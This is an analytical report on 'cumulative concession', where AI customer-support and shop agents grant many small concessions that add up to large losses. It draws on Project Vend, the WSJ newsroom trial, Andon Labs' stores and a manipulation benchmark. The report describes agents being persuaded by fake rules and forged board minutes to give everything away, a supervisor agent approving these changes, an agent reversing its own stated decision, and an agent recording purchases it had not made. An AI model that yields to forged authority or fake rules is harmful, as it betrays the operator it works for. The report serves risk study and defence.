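# Cumulative concession: AI agents drained by many individually reasonable requests

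## The problem and the terms needed to discuss it

Cumulative concession is the loss an organisation suffers when its AI agent grants small, reasonable requests from a great many people and the total is more than the organisation can sustain. This can happen even if no single grant is a mistake. The problem mostly concerns customer support, where companies now use software built on large language models to settle complaints, but an agent that hands out information can also give away too much in this way.

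OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes an agent as a language model that makes decisions, tools that let it look things up or change something in another system, and instructions that set out how it should behave. By the definition in OpenAI's *Building agents*, a program that only answers questions about a returns policy hardly counts as an agent, while one that can also send the refund does. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which catalogued 30 deployed systems, set a stricter test, requiring four properties of each: autonomy, the pursuit of complex goals, direct action through tools, and generality. A shop's support agent is weak on generality, but it can cost the shop money because it can act through tools.

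An agent has discretion when its instructions leave part of a decision to the model. OpenAI's practical guide gives refund approval as an example of work that suits an agent, because it involves judgement and exceptions. Companies already use agents for such work. Anthropic's *Lyft reduces customer support time by 87% with Claude*, a supplier's account of its own customer, describes an assistant that first handled drivers' questions and later riders' disputes over charges.

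A *concession* is anything of value that the agent grants at its discretion, such as a discount, refund, credit, free item, exception or piece of information. A *session* is one conversation between a user and the agent, after which the system normally clears the model's working context. Some products keep notes between sessions, but usually for one person at a time. Google Cloud defines memory on its agent platform as personalised information available across sessions "for a particular user". Such a memory may record that this customer received a credit in March, but it does not show how many other customers received one this week.

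Training does little to fill that gap. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual training data puts every request under a single "user" role, and that training then rewards the model for one combined measure of a good answer. The resulting model has no built-in representation of trade-offs between users. The paper's tests present a model with several people's conflicting requests at once. A support agent is in a harder position because it meets its customers one by one and never sees the conflict.

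### A retailer with a $15 credit

A fictional retailer's support agent handles 20,000 conversations a month and may grant a $15 credit for a credible complaint. The numbers are also invented, but this kind of policy is ordinary. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a test in which a support agent may offer a small goodwill credit but needs the finance department's approval for anything larger.

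The monthly cost is the number of conversations, times the share that end in a credit, times the size of the credit. If 4% of conversations end in a credit, the agent grants 800 credits at a cost of $12,000, which the retailer has budgeted. If the share rises to 12%, the agent grants 2,400 credits and the cost is $36,000. Every one of those credits may have followed a credible complaint, in which case the agent has obeyed its rule every time and still spent three times the budget.

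*Per-interaction compliance* is the share of single conversations in which the agent kept to its written rules. It can be 100% even in the expensive month. Written rules tend to apply to single conversations. The refund agent in *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of how well AI judges grade agents' work, has eight sensible rules, all about the case in hand. They include verifying the customer, looking up the order, reading the refund policy for the item, confirming eligibility, refunding exactly the authorised amount and replying accurately.

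An *aggregate limit* is a rule about the sum of concessions over all users in a period, such as "no more than $12,000 of credits a month". *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of a written limit that nothing enforces. A purchasing agent may spend up to $100 at a time without approval and up to $250 a day. It makes three purchases of $90, each of which passes the $100 check, but together they come to $270 and exceed the daily limit. The paper calls this a cumulative sum violation and argues that making the single-purchase check more accurate would not catch it, because the check never receives the total. The example is constructed, but the argument rests on logic and needs no experiment.

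*Aggregate compliance* means that the agent's decisions, taken together, stay within the aggregate limit and treat like cases alike. Meeting the first requirement can violate the second. Suppose the retailer stops all credits once it has spent $12,000. At the 12% rate, the agent grants about 80 credits a day, so the money runs out around the tenth of the month. The retailer stays within the limit, but aggregate compliance fails because everyone who complains later in the month gets nothing, including people whose complaints are just as good as those the agent granted credits for on the ninth.

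Evidence is mixed on whether better judgement in each case brings the total down. Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, built 2,500 complaint scenarios and tested seven models, released between 2024 and early 2026, in simulated conversations with customers. In the retail cases, the most generous model offered nearly four times as much goodwill on average as the least generous, so a retailer's total might change when it switches models, even with the same policy and customers. Extra training on good complaint handling roughly halved one small model's average offer and raised its scores for fair treatment. But when the researchers gave agents the customer's full story at the start, the agents handled complaints better and spent moderately more, perhaps because an agent that understands its customers well finds that more of them deserve something.

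### Four causes

The simplest way for the retailer to reach 12% is for honest demand to rise. For example, a courier might deliver parcels late across a whole region for a fortnight, giving three times as many customers as usual a real complaint. The retailer may well decide to pay them all and take the matter up with the courier.

A tip can have the same effect. Somebody posts on a bargain-hunting forum that the shop's chat assistant gives $15 to anyone who mentions a late parcel, and customers whose parcels came on time start to say theirs were late. An *opportunist* is a real customer who asks for a concession without a valid ground because others got one. A reader of the same post whose parcel really was late counts as honest demand, so one tip can increase both kinds of request. In Project Vend, Anthropic's trial of an AI shopkeeper, office staff similarly used other people's discounts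 to argue for their own. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025) argues in its introduction that exceptions which look like one-offs lead, when repeated, to free-riding, with costs that fall on others. Its experiments measure only an agent's first reply to a single manipulative message.

*Linked accounts* are several accounts controlled by one person or group. Suppose one person opens forty accounts, places a cheap order on each, complains once on each and collects $600 in total. A limit of one credit per customer doesn't prevent this, because the system treats each account as a separate customer. Kurady and colleagues list this among the limits of their proposed detector. If one person's activity is split across several identities, the detector's totals will be wrong even if its records are complete.

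The last cause is repeated attempts by a single customer. After the agent refuses a weak request, the customer opens a new session, rewords the request slightly and tries again. Suppose the agent wrongly grants such a request one time in ten and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is then 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 41% after five attempts and 65% after ten. An error rate that looks tolerable per conversation therefore understates a persistent customer's chance of success.

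Opportunists and people with linked accounts act in bad faith. Repeated requests can be made in good or bad faith, since a customer whom the agent wrongly refused has good reason to ask again. *Distributed social engineering* means spreading the persuasion of one agent over many people, accounts or sessions so that no single conversation looks like an attack. The term covers linked accounts and repeated requests from someone who knows the claim is false. It also covers a forum tip once people start using the tip to manipulate the agent. It never covers claims caused by a regional courier failure, although they may look the same on the monthly bill.

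### What one conversation can reveal

All four causes can lead a customer to write that a birthday present arrived three days late and that they are upset. The agent often decides with little more information than that. Ng and colleagues recorded when each agent first offered goodwill and how much of the customer's story had come out by then. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, made its first offer in its first reply in 92% of conversations, with about a fifth of the story disclosed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the two best performers, more often waited until its second reply, but by then only about a quarter of the story had come out.

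Asking more questions and checking the order would help with some of this. A delivery record can expose an opportunist who lies about when a parcel arrived, but it can't show whether a mug arrived cracked. Some of what is on file may also be unreliable. One task in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* includes a support ticket with a comment where the customer claims that a staff member has already agreed to a full refund and a discount.

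General suspicion is a bad substitute for evidence. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark of how stored memories mislead agents, counts it as an error when an agent picks up the belief from a forum that customers with high return rates intend to exploit the system, and starts to decline them automatically. A customer can have a high return rate just because they buy shoes in two sizes and send one pair back. An agent confined to one session lacks most of the evidence that separates the four causes, such as forty complaints with the same wording or a payment card that several accounts share.

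### Two neighbouring problems

A customer can also wear an agent down within one long conversation. Ng and colleagues found that very aggressive customers could push agents into giving too much. This is a serious weakness and may add to the total, but a reviewer can see in the transcript where the agent gave way, and better training or instructions may fix it. Cumulative concession, by contrast, can happen across 2,400 short, polite conversations with no pressure in any of them.

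A single large fraud is also a different problem, and companies have well-known defences against it. OpenAI recommends human oversight for high-stakes actions such as authorising large refunds, at least until the agent has proved reliable. A tool can also refuse any amount above a ceiling. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested an agent with a request for an immediate $1,200 refund against a $500 ceiling. In 60 trials of the system with the ceiling built in, no refund went over $500, but in nine the agent paid a smaller refund that its instructions did not allow. The ceiling limits the size of each payment but not the number of payments, so it would not stop a series of $15 credits.

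### Who or what is responsible for the sum?

The law on a single promise is fairly clear. Fortune (2025) reports that Air Canada had to refund a customer $880 after its chatbot made up a refund policy, although the airline argued that it was not responsible for the bot's actions. In the United Kingdom, the Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are responsible for an agent's actions just as they are for an employee's. So the retailer will have to honour its 2,400 credits. The practical question is who or what inside the retailer is responsible for their total.

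In many organisations, probably nobody notices when small concessions add up. The model has access to only one conversation. The credit tool checks that the amount is $15. A reviewer who follows the Competition and Markets Authority's advice will regularly read customer exchanges, check that each decision fits the request, and find that it does.

Slow procedures also used to limit concessions, if only roughly. According to PYMNTS's *L'Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026), an adviser at the cosmetics company once needed about 15 screens and 10 minutes to issue a discount code, and now types a prompt. At 10 minutes each, 2,400 codes would take 400 hours of staff time, and a manager would probably have asked why. The retailer's agent issues its credits in seconds, and nobody may see the total until an accountant does after the month has closed. Someone needs to be responsible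 for the total before then, with a running count of what the agent has granted and the authority to change what it may grant next.

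## What happened when an AI agent ran office shops

Project Vend is the fullest public record of an AI agent giving things away to real customers. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by letting them run small businesses, put a language model in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent chose the stock and set the prices, so it had much more discretion than the fictional retailer's support agent. Like that agent, it received requests for discounts, refunds and free items, and it had to answer each one while trying to make a profit.

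### Discounts that spread through an office

The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and a tablet for self-checkout. The first phase lasted a month, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost*. The agent, which Anthropic called Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It could search the web, change the checkout prices, keep notes and email Andon Labs to have the shelves restocked. Customers talked to it on the workplace chat app Slack.

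According to the instructions Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, the agent had to generate profits and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. This is a crude aggregate limit. It covers everything the shop earns and spends, so it gives little guidance on whether one more discount would be too many.

Employees talked Claudius into issuing numerous discount codes, as Anthropic reports, and many other people then used those discounts to bring down prices it had already quoted them. It also gave some items away, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. (One employee had asked for a cube of this very dense metal as a joke, and others then wanted metal items too.)

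In Project Vend, the price cuts after the quote most resemble the tip on a bargain-hunting forum. A customer whose colleague paid less can fairly argue for a lower price too, and an agent that tries to treat customers equally will find it hard to refuse. Consistency is normally good in a support agent, but here it could lead the agent to give one unwise discount to everyone who heard about it.

Claudius also offered Anthropic employees 25% off. One of them pointed out that employees made up 99% of its customers. If that was right and they all used the discount, the shop had cut its prices by about a quarter. A snack the shop bought for $3 and priced at $4 would then make no profit. But a reviewer who checked the sales one at a time would have found each discount correct, because the buyer was an employee.

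Claudius replied that this was an excellent point. After more discussion, it announced a plan to simplify its prices and eliminate discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Anthropic speculates that training as a helpful assistant made the model far too willing to agree to requests immediately, and it also describes learning and memory as substantial challenges in this phase. Claudius may therefore have lost track of its decision, or it may have remembered the decision and still agreed when the next person asked for a discount. The announcement did not remove its ability to issue the codes.

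The shop lost money, but Anthropic doesn't say how much of the loss came from discounts. The shop's value fell most steeply after Claudius bought a large batch of metal cubes, which it then sold for less than it had paid. It had quoted prices without doing any research, so it didn't know it was selling at a loss, and customers didn't need to ask for a discount to get a price below cost. Claudius also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. Someone who saw only the final balance could easily have blamed generosity for losses that happened because Claudius didn't know its costs.

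### A manager for the shopkeeper

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius now had software for tracking customers and orders, and its inventory system always showed what it had paid for each item. It could also collect payment before placing an order. Its instructions required it to research the price and delivery time of a newly requested product before quoting. This made its quotes higher and slower but more realistic, and Anthropic counts the procedure among the most effective changes. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

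Anthropic also gave Claudius a chief executive, a second agent called Seymour Cash, hoping to stop the indiscriminate discounts and free items. Seymour Cash set targets such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sale at a loss. In one message, it told Claudius that all financial decisions needed its approval and that no price could go below a 50% margin.

Adding the CEO agent seemed to work on those two measures. After it arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. Over the same period, though, refunds tripled and store credits doubled.

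Anthropic describes the refunds and credits as taking the place of discounts, and says that both meant forgoing the revenue entirely. A 25% discount on a $20 item costs the shop $5, while a full refund costs it $20, so one refund can cancel the saving from four discounts that the agent did not give. Whether the total went up or down depends on how much the shop was giving away in each form to begin with. Let *D*, *F*, *R* and *C* be the original monthly costs of discounts, free items, refunds and credits, and suppose the average size of each stayed the same. The new total is then

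0.2*D* + 0.5*F* + 3*R* + 2*C*,

which is higher than the old total whenever 2*R* + *C* is greater than 0.8*D* + 0.5*F*.

Anthropic published the changes without the starting amounts, so nobody outside the project can tell whether the shop's total concessions rose or fell. If the shop started with $400 of discounts and $100 in each of the other forms, the total would have fallen from $700 to $630. If refunds and credits started at $150 each instead, the total would have risen from $800 to $880.

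Refunds may also have increased because the business was growing. A shop that sells three times as much will probably have about three times as many orders go wrong. To show that customers got refunds in place of discounts, Anthropic would need to trace individual requests and find customers who were refused a discount and then received a refund or credit.

Still, the CEO's rules could plausibly have caused the shift. A minimum margin limits the price at the time of sale but not later refunds. Claudius was still inclined to please customers, and it could refund their money without breaking the rule.

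The same thing could happen to the fictional retailer. Suppose its agent can also refund orders, and in the expensive month the retailer tells it to grant no more than 800 credits. Another 1,600 customers would otherwise have received a credit. If the agent gives a quarter of them a refund averaging $40, the refunds cost $16,000. The report on credits shows $12,000, exactly on budget, but credits and refunds together cost $28,000. An aggregate limit therefore has to cover the total dollar value of every kind of concession the agent can grant.

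### Why the second agent approved so much

Seymour Cash denied more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently. It approved about eight times as many, or at least 800, for an approval rate of roughly 89%.

A good supervisor can have a high approval rate. If nine in ten of the requests had been justified, the CEO's approval rate would have been about right, and the prospect of a refusal may have discouraged Claudius from sending weaker ones. Anthropic doesn't say how many requests deserved approval. But it says that the pressure from the CEO "wasn't much help" and may have been a hindrance, and that the shop may have started making money in spite of it.

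Anthropic's explanation is that both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many of the same weaknesses. A second check helps most when it fails on different cases from the first. Suppose the shopkeeper is wrongly lenient in 20% of cases. If the supervisor misses a fifth of those errors, independently of what misled the shopkeeper, errors get through in 4% of all cases. But if the stories that persuade the shopkeeper also persuade the supervisor, nearly the whole 20% gets through.

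An engineer proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents, Claudius and Seymour Cash, were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts.

The shared model may not fully explain the problem. The CEO seems to have relied heavily on Claudius's reports in a private channel, and a supervisor running on any model would struggle to reject a claim if it saw only a sympathetic summary. The CEO's instructions mattered too, since Anthropic fixed some of its faults with firmer prompts. Anthropic did not report a trial with a different model as CEO, so it is unknown how much of the problem comes from using the same model in both roles. An operator who wants an AI supervisor should at least give it the order records directly and check a sample of its approvals by hand.

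### The newsroom that got everything for free

By late 2025 Anthropic's employees had been trying to trick Claudius for months and were losing interest, so the company offered the shop to the Wall Street Journal. Joanna Stern, the journalist who hosted it, described the three-week test in an article that To Vima republished. The agent started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 per purchase, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine* (2025).

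The first version used Sonnet 3.7, the model from phase one. With only a handful of people in the Slack channel, it kept strictly to its rules. Stern then opened the channel to nearly 70 journalists and found that the agent's resistance weakened the more they negotiated. One reporter, Katherine Long, spent hours and more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. Claudius eventually declared an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All", making everything free for what was meant to be a day.

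A colleague, Rob Barry, then told Claudius that it was breaking a Wall Street Journal rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. The rule was fake, but Claudius set every price to zero. Around the same time, it approved buying a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red, although the newsroom later returned the PlayStation.

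The published accounts do not explain how the agent bought a games console despite an $80 cap on purchases. Even if the cap had worked, it would not have stopped the agent from setting prices to zero, because it applied only to purchases.

After a week Anthropic and Andon Labs switched to the second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. The new version ended the free promotion and for a while rejected requests for lower prices. Long came back with forged board minutes and a PDF that presented the shop as a public-benefit corporation meant to bring fun to the newsroom. According to the minutes, the board had suspended all for-profit sales and the CEO's power to approve decisions. Claudius passed this on to Seymour Cash, which accepted it after the two agents discussed it, and everything was free again.

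### Small grants and large deceptions

These losses have different causes, and only some of them are cumulative concession.

| Loss | How it arose | Cumulative concession? |
|---|---|---|
| Discount codes, later price cuts and free snacks in phase one | Many small grants to different employees | Yes |
| Metal cubes sold below cost in phase one | A large purchase and prices quoted without research | Mostly no, although many people asked for metal items |
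| Refunds and store credits in phase two | Many grants, with a second agent approving lenient requests | Probably, if the total was too high |
| Zero prices in the newsroom | Two reporters' persuasion, including a fake rule | No |
| Console, fish and wine | A few unusual purchases | No |
| Second round of free goods in the newsroom | One set of forged documents | No |

The newsroom's loss of more than $1,000 is the most famous number from these trials, but it is weak evidence about small concessions. A handful of decisions caused most of the loss, and a person reading the chat could have identified each one. Requiring the agent to get human approval before setting all prices to zero would have prevented most of it. The discounts in phase one are much better evidence, but Anthropic did not publish what they cost.

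In the newsroom, Barry had to deceive the agent only once for all his colleagues to get free goods, including those who had never tried to trick it. Long's campaign may also have made Barry's deception easier, because Claudius had already run one free-for-all when Barry asked it to stop charging. Persuasion by several people in a shared channel can build up because the agent keeps some of the earlier conversation in its context. Each of the fictional retailer's customers gets a fresh session, so one customer can't make the agent easier for the next to persuade unless it carries something over between sessions.

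### Playful customers and no control group

The people in these trials were not ordinary shoppers. Anthropic says that its employees tried to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could talk to it. The journalists knew they were testing a machine, and a successful trick gave them something to write about. Most customers of a real shop won't spend hours trying to get a free bag of crisps. But a real shop may attract professional fraudsters, who have no reason to let the operator watch. The trials show that persuasion can work on such an agent, but they give little evidence of how often customers would try it.

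The fall in discounts is hard to interpret because employees' behaviour also changed. Anthropic says it helped that they had begun to tire of pressuring Claudius for deals. If employees asked for half as many discounts, the number granted would also halve without any improvement in the agent. The share of requests granted would be a more useful measure, calculated separately for requests with good and bad reasons.

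Anthropic and Andon Labs changed the model, tools, instructions and management between the phases, and they kept adjusting the system throughout, so even the boundary between the phases is unclear. They didn't run a second shop at the same time with the old set-up and similar customers. Anthropic can reasonably say that the new set-up as a whole did better than the first, but it can't credit the 80% fall in discounts to the CEO agent alone. The better model, the firmer prompts or the customers' boredom may explain some of it.

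A long-running agent can also fill up its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. Short support sessions mostly avoid this problem. Anthropic and Andon Labs told Stern that it may be why Claudius broke down in the newsroom, since the agent could more easily lose track of its goals as instructions and chat accumulated. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the test, added that the model had fewer guardrails than the versions Anthropic's customers use. For both reasons, the newsroom was a harsher test than a well-built support agent would normally face.

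Later trials suggest improvement, though the evidence is thin. In *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson says the office vending business was doing so well after six months that it became "a bit boring", and that he doubts humans could do much better now. He gives no figures for discounts or refunds, and his company has an interest in the result.

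The same article describes a new agent, Vendo, which about 25 Fortune journalists tried to trick before a conference. One of them sent it a fake letter on hotel letterhead telling it to treat a request as officially approved, and Vendo refused. The journalists had been asking for things like firearms and marijuana, and Petersson took the refusal as reassurance about illegal goods. It looks like progress since the forged board papers, but Vendo might still accept a forged letter that asks for free snacks.

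Vendo had more trouble with volume. When dozens of requests arrived at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had not made. It ordered everything in a rush the night before the conference. An agent that makes such errors in its own notes can't be trusted to keep a running total of what it has given away.

### A San Francisco store and a Stockholm café

Andon Labs moved on to two larger businesses in April 2026, and both were still losing money months later. Concessions don't appear to explain much of either loss.

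In San Francisco, the company gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and told it to open a shop, Andon Market, and make a profit. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a later model than any in Project Vend, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). A visiting reporter, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), said that by September the balance was down to $60,000 and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. The reporter found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon.

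Luna does give things away. Andon Market offers visitors free coffee, and during one clerk's shift two people left with free pins and stickers without buying anything. In the clearest case of a customer persuading it, Luna gave away a sweatshirt worth about $70 in return for a possible YouTube video, according to Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*, which draws on an NBC report. Luna would have had to give away about 570 such sweatshirts, or nearly four a day for five months, to account for a $40,000 fall in the balance, and the shop had very few visitors.

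The shop's prices suggest that it wasn't being generous. Shop Association, summarising a New York Times visit, mentions a $28 mug and a $14 handful of pistachios, and says that a scheduling mistake closed the shop for three days. In Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), the store's lead attendant says the staff were "not pushing sales". The shop could have lost money without being generous, because it had few customers, high prices, two employees and a large AI bill.

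PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Petersson told NBC the earlier vending agents had not understood how close they were to bankruptcy and kept buying. He said Luna understands its balance better. Knowing the balance may help an agent to be careful, but it does not ensure that the agent applies its own rules. Luna was most persistently lenient towards an employee who arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan reports that Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it. For months it issued warnings and arranged extra training, and it recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the policy. Luna made repeated exceptions for one person, and no single late arrival seemed to call for more than another warning.

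The Stockholm café, which an agent called Mona runs on Google's Gemini, started with about $21,000. Within weeks it had spent over $16,000 and taken $5,700 in sales, according to Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. Daily Sabah notes that much of the money went on one-time setup costs. Some went on bad orders, such as 3,000 rubber gloves and 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. The egg order appears in a list quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). Andon Labs blamed the ordering on earlier purchases dropping out of Mona's context window.

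PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that a customer paid the café $952 for 300 free-coffee codes. The café therefore earned a little over $3 a cup, so this was a sale rather than a larger version of the vending-machine giveaway.

Qahwa World's *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* (2026) put the café's early traffic at 50 to 80 customers a day. Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (2026) reports that by November the café was recording fewer than 10 purchases on most days, and that on many days running Mona cost at least as much as the café took in. At that volume, giving every buyer a free $5 coffee would cost less than $50 a day.

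## Estimating how much can be lost, and to whom

An operator can estimate its exposure before release by dividing the expected users into groups. For each group it needs the number of people who will ask in a month (*n*), the chance that the agent grants the request (*p*) and the cost of a grant (*c*). Multiplying these gives the cost of the group, and adding up the groups gives the exposure *E*:

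*E* = *n*₁*p*₁*c*₁ + *n*₂*p*₂*c*₂ + …

The fictional retailer's monthly budget of 800 credits might go to 500 customers with honest complaints and 300 opportunists. Both groups tell the same story, so the agent grants every request and *p* is 1. Then forum users share a tip about the credit, and the number of opportunists rises to 1,900.

| Group | Asking before the tip | Cost | Asking after the tip | Cost |
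|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest complainants | 500 | $7,500 | 500 | $7,500 |
| Opportunists | 300 | $4,500 | 1,900 | $28,500 |
| Total | 800 | $12,000 | 2,400 | $36,000 |

The agent's behaviour did not change after the tip, but opportunists' share of the money rose from three-eighths to nearly four-fifths.

Better checking would help, but it would have to be very accurate. If the agent looked up each delivery and caught half of the 1,900 opportunists, the bill would still be $21,750. To get back to $12,000, the agent would have to refuse 84% of the opportunists without refusing anyone honest.

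### Why the number asking is hardest to predict

The retailer knows the cost of a grant fairly well. Counting each credit at $15 slightly overstates the cost, because some customers never spend theirs. The retailer can measure the chance of a grant by testing the agent. The number of people who will ask is much harder to estimate, and its only firm upper limit is the number of conversations. If all 20,000 conversations ended in a credit, the credits would cost $300,000 that month.

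Past months are a poor guide to this number. If customers complain independently of one another, a monthly count that averages 800 has a standard deviation of about 28 (the square root of 800). A budget with 10% to spare would then be enough in almost every month, and the retailer might see steady totals for years. But when hundreds of people act on the same posted tip, their complaints are no longer independent.

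One way to estimate the effect of a tip is to multiply the number of customers it reaches by the share who would act on it. A post that reached 8,000 customers and persuaded a fifth of them would produce the 1,600 extra opportunists in the example. Whether a fifth is realistic depends on what share of ordinary customers are willing to cheat a shop, and the best evidence on that comes from product returns.

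### How many customers exploit refund rules

NRF and Happy Returns' *2025 Retail Returns Landscape* (2025) combines two American surveys by a retail trade body and a returns company. One covered 2,006 shoppers who had returned an online purchase in the past year, and the other covered 358 professionals at large retailers. Of the shoppers, 45% thought it acceptable to bend the rules on a return. Between 18% and 21% admitted to each of four outright frauds: sending back an empty box, a decoy item or fewer items than they claimed, or tampering with the return label. More of them, 27%, admitted to returning clothes or other goods after using them.

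These admission rates may be too high. Nearly the same share of people admitted to each of four different tricks, which could mean that some respondents ticked every box. The sample also left out everyone who had returned nothing. Retailers that track fraud report that 9% of returns are fraudulent, but the share of shoppers who cheat could be larger if most of them do so only occasionally.

Appriss Retail (2026), which sells software to reduce such losses, analysed returns across 250 million customer identifiers. It attributed about 2% of the $706 billion returned in 2025 to fraud and 12% to abuse of return policies. The gap between 2% and 9% shows how much estimates depend on definitions and methods. Still, if abuse costs retailers about six times as much as fraud, an estimate of losses that counts only fraud will be far too low.

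Total losses are harder to use. Singsit (2026), in *ReBound Returns' analysis reveals £29m losses from retail returns fraud*, reports a returns company's count of potentially fraudulent returns over 11 months. To turn the £29 million into a rate, a retailer would have to divide it by the total value of the returns analysed.

None of these figures is a direct estimate of the share of customers who would act on a forum tip. Lying to a chat agent takes less effort than posting an empty box, so more people might do it. But the shoppers were reporting a whole year's behaviour, and the retailer needs a monthly figure. The estimate should therefore be a wide range. If 2% of the 8,000 readers acted on the tip, the extra cost would be $2,400, and if 20% did, it would be $24,000.

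Evidence on how tips spread is mostly anecdotal. In NRF's *Rethinking return fraud in retail* (2026), David Sobie, the chief executive of Happy Returns, says that organised fraudsters recruit on social media and share methods that others can repeat. According to his company's data, organised networks account for nearly one in five fraudulent orders. The company sells protection against these networks, but even by its count most fraudulent orders come from others. In the 2025 survey, 80% of shoppers said that they tell friends and family about a bad returns experience at least some of the time, so word of an easy $15 probably spreads among ordinary customers too.

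### Photographs that no longer prove much

Asking for a photograph used to make a false damage claim harder, which lowered *p* for opportunists, but image generators have weakened that check. Modern Retail's *From Boll & Branch to Bogg, brands are battling a surge* (2026) describes a customer of the bedding company Boll & Branch who claimed that some sheets had arrived torn. The chief executive, Scott Tannen, noticed that the rip didn't look like frayed cotton and that one picture carried an AI watermark. A review of recent support tickets found a handful of similar images, but it may have missed others, because checking by eye tends to catch only clumsy fakes.

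The more alarming figures come from Forter, a fraud-prevention company. Retail Gazette's *Retailers face surge in AI-generated fake damage claims and refund scams* (2026) reports Forter's finding that such claims are the fastest-growing form of return abuse, although they could still be rare. Home of Direct Commerce's *80 per cent of retail fraud uses AI and returns abuse rising* (2026) describes a more useful case, an $800,000 fraud ring that Forter stopped. Its members bought cheap items, sent in doctored pictures of damage, took instant refunds and kept the goods. If the average refund were $40 (an invented figure), that would be 20,000 claims.

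A Chinese court case shows the same method on a smaller scale. 肖 (2026) reports in *AI“图”谋不轨乱象频发，电商售后如何堵住漏洞？* that a court in Hengshan, Hunan province, convicted a man of fraud for using AI-made pictures of rotten durians and other expensive fruit to claim refunds. He claimed refunds on more than 100 orders, worth over 16,000 yuan in total, and resold the fruit, which was in fact good. The average claim was around 160 yuan, or a little over $20. To a seller, any one of these claims would have looked like an ordinary complaint about bad fruit.

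The exposure formula counts a person once for each account they have. Wang Jialin, a lawyer whom 肖 interviewed, points out that a fraudster can return under another account after a ban. An estimate based on the number of real people would miss this. Live monitoring, rather than the formula, should find the links between accounts.

### How often manipulation works

Some customers will go beyond lying and try to manipulate the model itself. Zhang's December 2025 benchmark estimates *p* for this group. It covers ten service domains, including an airline, a hotel, a bank and a second-hand marketplace, and has 100 scripts in which a customer tries to get something the agent should not give. The scripts fall into five families, ranging from claiming false authority to disguising the request.

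Five models each wrote one reply to every script. Two AI judges, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored each reply from 0 to 5 on how fully the agent complied. A score of 4 or 5 counted as a success for the customer. Both judges were also among the models under test.

The airline agent gave way most often, at about 56%, followed by the hotel front desk at 28%. Rates were between 13% and 17% for the bank, the car dealer and an electronics shop's hotline, and between 2% and 6% for the housing, healthcare and second-hand marketplace agents. Rates also differed greatly between models, even after Zhang adjusted for the domain and the judge.

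| Model | Success rate of the manipulative messages | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 26.5% | 20.9–31.7% |
| GPT-5 | 22.5% | 16.1–26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.0% | 10.2–19.0% |
| GPT-4o | 8.5% | 5.7–12.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.5% | 3.9–10.7% |

GPT-5 did worse than the older GPT-4o, so a newer model isn't necessarily harder to manipulate. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so anyone who needs a figure for a current model will have to rerun the test.

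The ranking of domains is less reliable than it looks. With 100 scripts over ten domains, each rate depends on about ten scripts, and the requests are not equivalent. Many healthcare scripts ask for private medical records, and a model may refuse those requests more readily than a request to waive a fare difference. The written instructions for the online shop also explicitly forbid creating discounts, while those for the airline do not. So it is hard to say whether airlines are especially exposed or this airline agent had weak instructions and requests that were hard to refuse.

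The agreement between the judges is also weaker evidence than it seems. Zhang calculates the reported rank correlation of 0.90 from only five pairs of numbers, the success rates each judge gave the five families. The judges therefore put the families in nearly the same order, but could still disagree about many individual replies. Scores that a judge failed to return were filled in by hand according to the paper's main text, but left out according to an appendix.

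The agents in the benchmark had no tools, so in practice a payment system might have blocked some of the refunds they promised. Only the first reply was scored, so an agent that refused might have given in later in the conversation. Zhang recommends using the results to compare risks within the benchmark, which seems right. The results are a poor substitute for the operator's own measurement of *p*.

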